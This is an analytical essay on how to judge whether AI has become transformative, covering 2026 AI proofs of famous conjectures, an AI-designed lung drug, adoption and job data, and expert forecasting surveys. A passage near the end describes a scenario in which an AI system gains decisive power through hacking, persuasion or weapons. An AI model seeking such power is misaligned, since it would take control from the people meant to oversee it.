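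But they had no paper to read. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

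On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. They also made a 300,000-line version meant to be easier to read. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein tracks these checks and rewrites in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). His 265-page guide reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one essential bound.

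### Puzzle-solving and understanding

In Kuhn's terms, both results look like normal science, as proofs of famous conjectures usually do. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those are now theorems. A disproof would have been much closer to a crisis.

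The methods could still open a new field if other mathematicians learn to use long chains of theta lifts on their own problems, but it is too early to tell. An earlier attempt was clearly incremental. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That work drew on decades of human research.

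The evidence is stronger that AI has changed how mathematicians make discoveries, which the science test also counts. OpenAI released hundreds more solutions to open questions in October. Checking a major proof used to take months, but checking the Riemann proof took a day. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation. Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. AI caused most of these changes in mathematicians' ordinary work within a few months.

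Many leading mathematicians think the changes are harmful. On 11 September, between the two big proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem was useful because anyone who solved it had probably found a new idea, which others could then discuss, simplify and eventually put in textbooks. If a company rushes out the answer without a proper explanation, mathematicians don't learn the idea behind it.

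The Navier-Stokes problem illustrates their point. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling it would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate, because engineers and forecasters already know what their methods can do, and that most of its value lay in the new mathematics people would develop while trying to solve it. He worried that an AI-generated solution would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further progress.

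In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread across thousands of pages that no individual could fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, as it sometimes has with human work. The precedent is good but not exact, because somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, while a proof written by an AI system can exist without anyone having understood any part of it.

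In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists, arguing that mathematicians should want proofs that people can share and understand, not just formal ones that a machine can check. They are right that the Riemann proof has so far given people little insight, but "empty" is too strong. The hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis are secure whether or not anyone understands why it is true, and Sernau's version suggests that people may understand why fairly soon.

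Buckmaster called the September result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion. In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), the same two philosophers ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison fits the contest between human and machine better than it fits mathematics itself, because chess has one starting position and fixed rules, while mathematicians invent new objects to study and choose which questions about them are interesting.

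### A drug for scarred lungs

Mathematics is an unusual science because a computer program such as Lean can check whether an answer is right, and medicine has no equivalent. In 2025 Nature Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule.

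Doctors in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses of a drug for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day could then breathe out 98 ml more air after a deep breath than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. Because the groups were so small, the margins of error overlap (11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo). The trial was mainly meant to test whether the drug was safe, and it was too short to show whether patients live longer.

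This encouraging result shows that AI can contribute to a drug that reaches patients in a trial, but it is not a paradigm shift. AI helped with the target and the molecule, and doctors then tested the drug as they would any other. The trial would have taken 12 weeks however quickly AI had designed the molecule. AI easily passes the science test in mathematics because it has changed how people work there, but one small trial can't establish the same for medicine.

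### Who uses AI

Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work", published in November, found that in the third quarter of 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year. About seven in ten of those who used AI at work therefore did not use it daily. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, says that most people use AI every day, but surveys of American workers give lower figures, at least for use at work.

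A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. The share of workers whose employer uses AI can differ from the share of firms that use it, because firms vary in size. If one firm with 97 employees uses AI and three firms with one employee each do not, 25% of the firms use it, but 97% of the workers have an employer that does.

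Young people also use AI outside work. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, 404 Media reported in November. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced friends for most of them.

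These figures are large for such a new technology, but they measure use, not change in how people live. Edgerton compares a technology with the best alternative. Without a chatbot, people would write their own emails and find recipes with a search engine. AI has changed life much more for a student who talks to it every night about things they would never tell another person.

The best evidence would be time-use diaries showing that people spend their days differently because of AI. Smith describes people who still drive to work or take the train, sit in front of a computer, scroll on their phones and collect their pay. That seems right for most people, but it is an impression and would miss changes inside the office, such as programmers now supervising AI agents.

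### Whether AI has taken people's jobs

Losing a job, or never getting a first one, is a large change in everyday life, so employment figures may be a better measure of that change than surveys of AI use. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. In August, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

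Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in November that young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects. A fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI is evidence of AI's effect only if other occupations did better. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 10% in exposed occupations and by 8% in the rest. If hiring would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, AI explains about 2 points of the 10% fall, and something else, such as a weak economy, explains the other 8.

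The Stanford result is more worrying because it is a comparison with peers, but it can't rule out other influences on software firms and similar employers. On a cautious reading, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in exposed jobs but has not yet had a clear effect on employment as a whole. Noahpinion makes the same point about the whole workforce, and notes that long-distance lorry driving employs slightly more Americans than it did ten years ago.

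AI doesn't yet pass the everyday-life test for most people, though it may already do so for programmers, research mathematicians and some teenagers. Similarly, electricity had changed life in American cities by 1929 but not on most farms.

### Productivity so far

AI is much further from passing the scale test. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 0.8% in 2025, less than a third of the minimum of about 2.7% in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition of transformative AI. Smith describes recent productivity growth as fairly robust but not amazing.

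The 2025 figure shows that the AI of that year, which already had hundreds of millions of users, was not producing a new industrial revolution. One or two years of faster growth would not have been enough to count as one, since the six measures on Muehlhauser's charts changed over generations. The figure predates the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't show what those models will do to the economy.

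### Why life looks much the same

Smith wrote his essay soon after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He thinks machines smarter than people have arrived, and he is puzzled that so little else has changed. The writers he quotes disagree about whether something is blocking AI's effects or extra intelligence is worth less than people expected.

Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, including the way institutions govern themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. If they are right, the effects are only delayed, and better rules or managers could bring them forward.

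François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of intelligence, suspects that there is limited room for gains from making AI more intelligent. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. He grants that machines are faster than people and remember more, but says that people can mostly get those advantages from ordinary tools.

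The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with Chollet's argument. Mathematicians had computers, libraries and one another for decades without finding the proof, which took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. Claude's advantage may have been only its speed and memory, as Chollet might say, but then speed and memory matter more than he suggests.

Clifford Sosin's version of the argument is harder to refute. He thinks intelligence fills the gaps between known facts. In his view, it does this very well in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much less well in complex systems, where somebody has to find new facts. "The limit is contact with reality", he writes. The proofs of 2026 and the slow testing of rentosertib both fit his view.

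Smith adds an argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measuring everything a thousand times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements could not avoid this error growth. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

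But Smith doesn't think these limits will keep AI's effects small. A country can build data centres and robots faster than it can produce more people, so each worker could direct many machines. He also thinks AI could learn the small tricks that make some factories better than others. Nobody at the German company Zeiss can fully explain how it makes such good mirrors for chipmaking machines, because the knowledge is spread across hundreds of employees. Sensors might record what they all do, and AI might then find improvements that no single employee could see.

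His most speculative suggestion is that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp but simple enough for AI to use. Language may be one example, since AI writes fluently although linguists never reduced language to simple rules. If economies or plasmas behave the same way, AI could open fields of science that people could use without understanding, which the medallists would presumably find depressing.

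The first two suggestions don't require AI to be smarter than people. They are arguments for the importance of ordinary work, and they fit the slow history of factory electricity, whose benefits came when owners rearranged the whole building. But Smith offers possible mechanisms without measuring how large their effects are.

### How much the calm proves

Mowshowitz titles one section of his article on the Riemann proof "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can build a normal bomb from it yet, but the same process could enrich it to weapons grade. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work on anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making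 AI".

The analogy assumes the point in dispute. Engineers know from physics that most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done at 15%, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky's view on AI research, but not on the many tasks that are hard to test.

His argument about the calm is stronger. An uneventful year counts against a theory only if the theory predicted events. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely: that AI will change society gradually, and that it will cause an upheaval in the 2030s. Under the first view, 2026 has a 95% chance of looking normal, and under the second, 90%. After a normal 2026, that person should lower the probability of the second view from 50% to about 49%. If the second view were instead that everything would change as soon as machines outdid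 the best mathematicians, and a normal year had only a 20% chance under it, its probability should fall to about 17%.

Smith says that many people in AI safety expected a superintelligent machine to improve itself explosively soon after it appeared. If such a machine has arrived, as Smith believes, the calm since then is evidence against their view. They can reply that it hasn't arrived, because AI that excels at proofs may still be worse than people at running a company or a laboratory.

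### Mathematicians before lorry drivers

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate many ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research. Events in 2026 seemed at first to contradict this, because AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics while lorry drivers kept their jobs.

Their prediction, however, covered a researcher's whole job, and proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's. Alpöge chose the problem and steered Claude towards the right setting. Other people are now working out what the proof means, and they also teach students. So AI has not fully automated mathematics, just as it has not fully automated medical science by helping to design one drug. The predicted waves of job losses have not clearly arrived either, so it is not yet known whether they or the full automation of research will come first.

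Erdil and Barnett also expected research to speed up greatly only after AI had mastered messy, practical work. That prediction has turned out wrong for mathematics but still looks reasonable for medicine.

Smith doesn't expect mathematicians to lose their jobs in large numbers. Many have tenure, and he thinks people will still be needed to teach, explain what AI has found and decide which problems are worth solving, none of which requires being better than Claude at proving theorems.

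## How the choice of test changes a forecast of transformative AI

In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that AI would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution by 2036. Such a transition is hard to recognise while it is happening. Halfway through that period, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and lorry drivers still have jobs, and people who agree on both facts can disagree about whether the forecast is coming true. Forecasters have tried several ways to make the question more precise, and the probability they reach depends heavily on which one they choose.

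### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale has ten levels. As with earthquakes, he says, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it and about a tenth as common. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 5 is something like the leading brand of windscreen wipers. The newsletter thezvi quotes his descriptions of the higher levels, which come to roughly this:

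| Level | What the technology does | Silver's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it; a candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Measurably affects people's everyday lives; one of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Disrupts society broadly; a candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
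| 9 | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet | AI taking control from humans |

The levels apply different tests, even though they are numbered as a single scale. Level 7 is the everyday-life test, while level 9 is close to the scale test. A technology can apparently reach level 9 without fitting the description of level 7, since nuclear weapons are at level 9 despite their small effect on most people's days. An AI companion that every teenager talked to each night might fit level 7 well but never come near level 9.

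No level of the scale measures what people know. In 1962, the structure of DNA had remade biology but done little for patients, so it would have scored perhaps a 6, for disrupting its field. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher today.

People also disagree about how to rate familiar inventions. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, thinks this is absurd, and readers he polled ranked the microwave higher. With this much disagreement about existing inventions, people are unlikely to agree on how to rate AI in 2040.

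### What the LEAP panel expects by 2040

The largest set of forecasts on this scale comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", most of whom earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

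Respondents give the probability that each level from 5 to 10 will match AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040, with the probabilities totaling 100%. The Institute shortened Silver's descriptions and added the Industrial Revolution to the examples for level 9, which brings that level close to Karnofsky's definition. The Institute will never declare an answer, because it regards the question as inherently subjective, so it offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead.

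According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Adding these up from the top gives three quite different forecasts of "transformative" AI:

| AI is transformative if it matters at least as much as | Experts | Superforecasters |
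| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity (levels 8 to 10) | 70% | 65.5% |
| Agriculture or the Industrial Revolution (levels 9 and 10) | 35% | 31.5% |
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |

The probability experts give to transformative AI by 2040 doubles, from 35% to 70%, when the standard drops from the Industrial Revolution to electricity. This gap is much bigger than the one between experts and superforecasters. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the chance of transformative AI by 2040. The chance would be higher than 70% on the everyday-life test, since level 7 would count too.

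The scale is logarithmic, so the small probabilities at the top matter more than they seem to. Silver never says what the scale measures, but suppose level 8 counts as 1 hypothetical unit of impact, level 9 as 10 and level 10 as 100. The experts' expected impact is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or 13.75 units, 11 of which come from level 10. Lowering the probability of level 10 from 11% to 5% would therefore change the expected impact much more than moving ten percentage points from level 8 to level 7.

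The Institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of these experts who chose level 8 as the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. Still, about three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

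The panelists gave all of these answers before the autumn's proofs. A panelist who treats proofs of famous theorems as a sign of how AI will affect society would presumably give higher numbers now, while one who looks for changes at home and at work has had less reason to revise their answers.

### Longer lives and more money, but no more happiness

A later survey, run from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about specific outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares what panelists expect if AI's abilities improve slowly up to 2030 with what they expect if the improvement is rapid.

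About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Life expectancy in the United States, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Growth in advanced economies has averaged about 2% a year for two decades. The median expert expects 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

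Under the scale test, the median expert's rapid-progress world would pass as transformative on productivity but fall well short of the industrial revolution on health. The extra ten years of life are more than three times what Muehlhauser calculated for a universal cure for cancer, but little more than a quarter of the 36 years he associates with the industrial era. If hours worked stay constant and labour's share of income is 0.6, growth of 5% implies total factor productivity growth of about 3% a year in the textbook growth model, just above the 2.7% minimum in the definition by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal.

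Happiness hardly changes in any of the forecasts. People around the world rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average, and most groups expect about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI improves. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the figure either. But everyday life can change without making people happier. In the spring survey, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. That would be a large change in everyday life that neither GDP nor life expectancy would measure.

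Experts also predicted the average amount American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users can raise such an average substantially, as with Facebook.

Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term. They blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths, a view roughly consistent with the history of germ theory.

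### Four markers that people could check

None of this gives a forecaster a clear finishing line, so researchers have proposed more definite ones.

A growth threshold is the easiest test to check because statisticians already publish the figures. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal base theirs on total factor productivity. Davidson discusses a much stricter one, 30% yearly GDP growth. Both would miss most of what AI does for free or in the home.

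Another marker is the share of paid work that AI can do. Karnofsky's version requires AI that can do the jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, or most of its full-time jobs. LEAP's version, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as a person. Both versions are based on what AI is able to do, and AI could take many more years to reach a threshold based on the work it actually does.

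The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date experts gave was 2050. A forecaster who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of it happening by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, not 50%.

People worried about runaway progress tend to prefer automated research as the marker. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They changed their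 minds after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

That marker depends on a choice between staff and computers that no company is likely to face, so outsiders will have to infer what Anthropic would choose.

The last approach is to let a panel vote. LEAP's AGI question already works this way, since the answer depends on what more than half of the panelists agree on. Voters can consider things that no statistic measures, but the result also depends on who is on the panel and how each member reads the definition.

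### One imagined 2035

Suppose that by 2035 AI finds most new results in mathematics, materials science and basic biology, and AI companies no longer need human researchers. Hundreds of new drugs are in trials, but doctors can prescribe only a few. AI could do jobs that earn 55% of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people, but it does only 15% of paid work, because firms, regulators and customers are slow to change. GDP in rich countries grows by 3% a year and hours worked are flat. On a typical day, most people travel to work and ask a chatbot a few questions.

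| Test or marker | Met in this 2035? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science test | Yes | AI has changed how scientists make discoveries |
| Everyday-life test | No | Most people's days are much the same |
| Scale test | Not yet | Income and health have improved only a little faster than before |
| GDP growth of 30% a year | No | Growth is 3% |
| Total factor productivity growth of at least 2.7% | No | It is about 1.8%, by the same textbook model |
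| AI *can* do work that earns half of all wages | Yes | It can do 55% |
| AI *does* half of all paid work | No | It does 15% |
| Automated AI research | Yes | The companies would choose the machines |
| LEAP's vote on AGI | Probably not | AI has to beat strong professionals in every desk job |
| Level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale | Probably not | Its effects so far look more like a 7 or a low 8 |

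Several of the answers could change within a few years without further progress in AI. If the drugs pass their trials and firms reorganise, this world could meet the growth threshold by 2045. Karnofsky's research route might then also apply, and historians might date the transition to the early 2030s.

The choice of marker can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI do. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance that AI has stalled by 2035, a 60% chance of the 2035 described above, and a 20% chance that AI has transformed both research and ordinary life by then. One of them counts automated research as transformative and so gives an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035, while the other uses the productivity threshold and gives 20%. They would seem to disagree about AI even though they expect the same things to happen.

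### How forecasts of mathematical milestones fared

Milestones in mathematics should avoid this problem, because a proof either exists or doesn't. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

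AI systems produced two such proofs within fifteen months, but the question is still open. The rules, as given by Murphy and colleagues, require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. The assistance counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

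The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from September, says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and adds that the required human understanding is still to come.

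Some panelists gave low numbers because the Institute can't award a prize until at least two years after publication. LEAP's rules require only a report that somebody has found a solution, so the delay may not matter. These panelists were partly forecasting when the Institute could award a prize, so their answers are a poor guide to what they thought AI could do.

The forecasts for the mathematics were still too low. Sceptics on the panel argued that these problems needed deep new concepts that current AI couldn't produce, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might be twelve to eighteen months from solving one of them. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a different company solved close to the date he had suggested.

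A single outcome can help us choose between forecasters. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance of a "yes" by 2030, and the least confident quarter gave 10% or less. If the question resolves "yes" by then, the result will favour the confident group by at least five to one. That result alone wouldn't show that a 20% forecast was foolish, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

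Forecasters on the website Metaculus did no better. In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. On related questions, forecasters expected the next solution to any of the problems in September 2031 and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for Riemann was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was about 2035 just before the announcement. He cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did even worse when asked about a 40-day window. It gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

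A similar-sounding Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has much stricter terms. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. The median of its 17 forecasts was December 2035. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents that solved Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge steered Claude, so it isn't clear that either proof would qualify even after publication. The forecast could therefore turn out to be about right under the question's terms, even though it didn't anticipate the two proofs that most people would say it was about.

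### What a missed milestone implies for everyday life

Experts' forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were years too slow, but their other forecasts are not necessarily too slow as well. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland seemed to expect the milestones to arrive together. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* quotes him as saying, before the proof, that if AI could prove the hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems".

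Forecasts of AI's abilities do seem to have been too low in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. In a small example from LEAP's spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already recorded 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

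But a forecast about everyday life depends on adoption as well as ability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and a 20% chance that, if it can, most offices will have reorganised around it by then. The chance of both is 10%. If the proofs of 2026 raise the first number to 90%, the chance of both rises to 18%. Perhaps it should rise a little more, because earlier ability leaves more time for adoption. But it should stay far below 90%, because a proof in number theory is almost no evidence of how fast offices reorganise.

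Medicine has the same gap between what AI can do and how much it is used. LEAP's experts expect drugs discovered with AI to make up 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Successful drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years from the first phase of trials to approval, so one that entered trials in 2026 might reach patients in about 2037. A forecaster who was wrong about Navier–Stokes therefore has no particular reason to change the forecast of drug sales for 2030.

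Skill at predicting AI's abilities may not carry over to predicting its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" and found that its technical forecasts held up while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a reason to be careful with confident predictions of social upheaval from people with excellent technical records, and equally a reason not to assume that experts who were too cautious about AI's mathematical abilities are also too cautious about its social effects.

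People can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, the implied chance on a real-money market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who is not an AI sceptic, called that an overreaction.

### Whether growth figures would come too late

Kokotajlo has argued since 2020 that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to change the outcome. An AI system, or a small group controlling one, might gain decisive power through hacking, persuasion or new weapons long before businesses had rebuilt themselves around AI. If this happened in May 2031, anyone waiting for 10% GDP growth before acting would have waited too long, because GDP might grow by only 3% that year and statisticians wouldn't publish the first full-year estimate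 until 2032.

The argument shows persuasively that ordinary growth is weak evidence that nothing decisive has happened, since political power can change hands in a week and factory electricity took decades to raise productivity. It doesn't show that a decisive event is likely.

The usual objection to forecasting a point of no return is that nobody can score the forecast. If Kokotajlo said that it would come in 2029, people in 2030 could still disagree about whether it had, and its date might become clear only much later, if ever. A forecaster who never risks being wrong has little reason to improve, and readers can't tell which forecasters to trust. The great advantage of GDP growth is that two people with opposite views can bet on it and agree who won.

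Both sides seem right about different uses. Economic growth is a suitable test for someone who wants to know how much richer people will be, but it gives poor early warning. It would be better to measure things that should change sooner, such as the pace of AI research inside companies or the range of decisions that people let AI make alone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do roughly this when they base their dates on METR's estimate. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check it the way they can check a country's accounts.

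### How a vote share became a probability

In its first survey, LEAP tried to turn a vague question into one that could be scored, which caused a dispute. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best human minds and does years of research in days, weeks or months. The Institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

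The survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

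titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, 10% of the panel will say so anyway. The best estimate of the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. An expert with more faith in the panel would give a number closer to 20%. The answer mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about colleagues, and no one can separate them afterwards. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and probably others did too.

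The Institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, saying that they wanted a question they could score in 2030 and that they trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. They also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which titotal accepted as a fair point. But the 23% was probably the number most readers wanted, and it doesn't measure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

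Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, because it included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Offering it as the lowest option, Bouchard argued, might push all the answers up. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Events since then have supported those panelists on mathematics, where the slow scenario still had people making nearly all the breakthroughs, but not yet on robots that load dishwashers.

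titotal's suggested repair is simple. Ask experts how likely they think each scenario is, and accept that nobody can score the answer. Then ask separately how the panel will vote, which the Institute can score. For 2030 the panelists will also have to remember that the question covers only what AI can do, not how widely people use it. In a year like the imagined 2035, with brilliant laboratories and ordinary offices, a panelist who forgot that instruction could easily vote for a slower scenario than one who remembered it.
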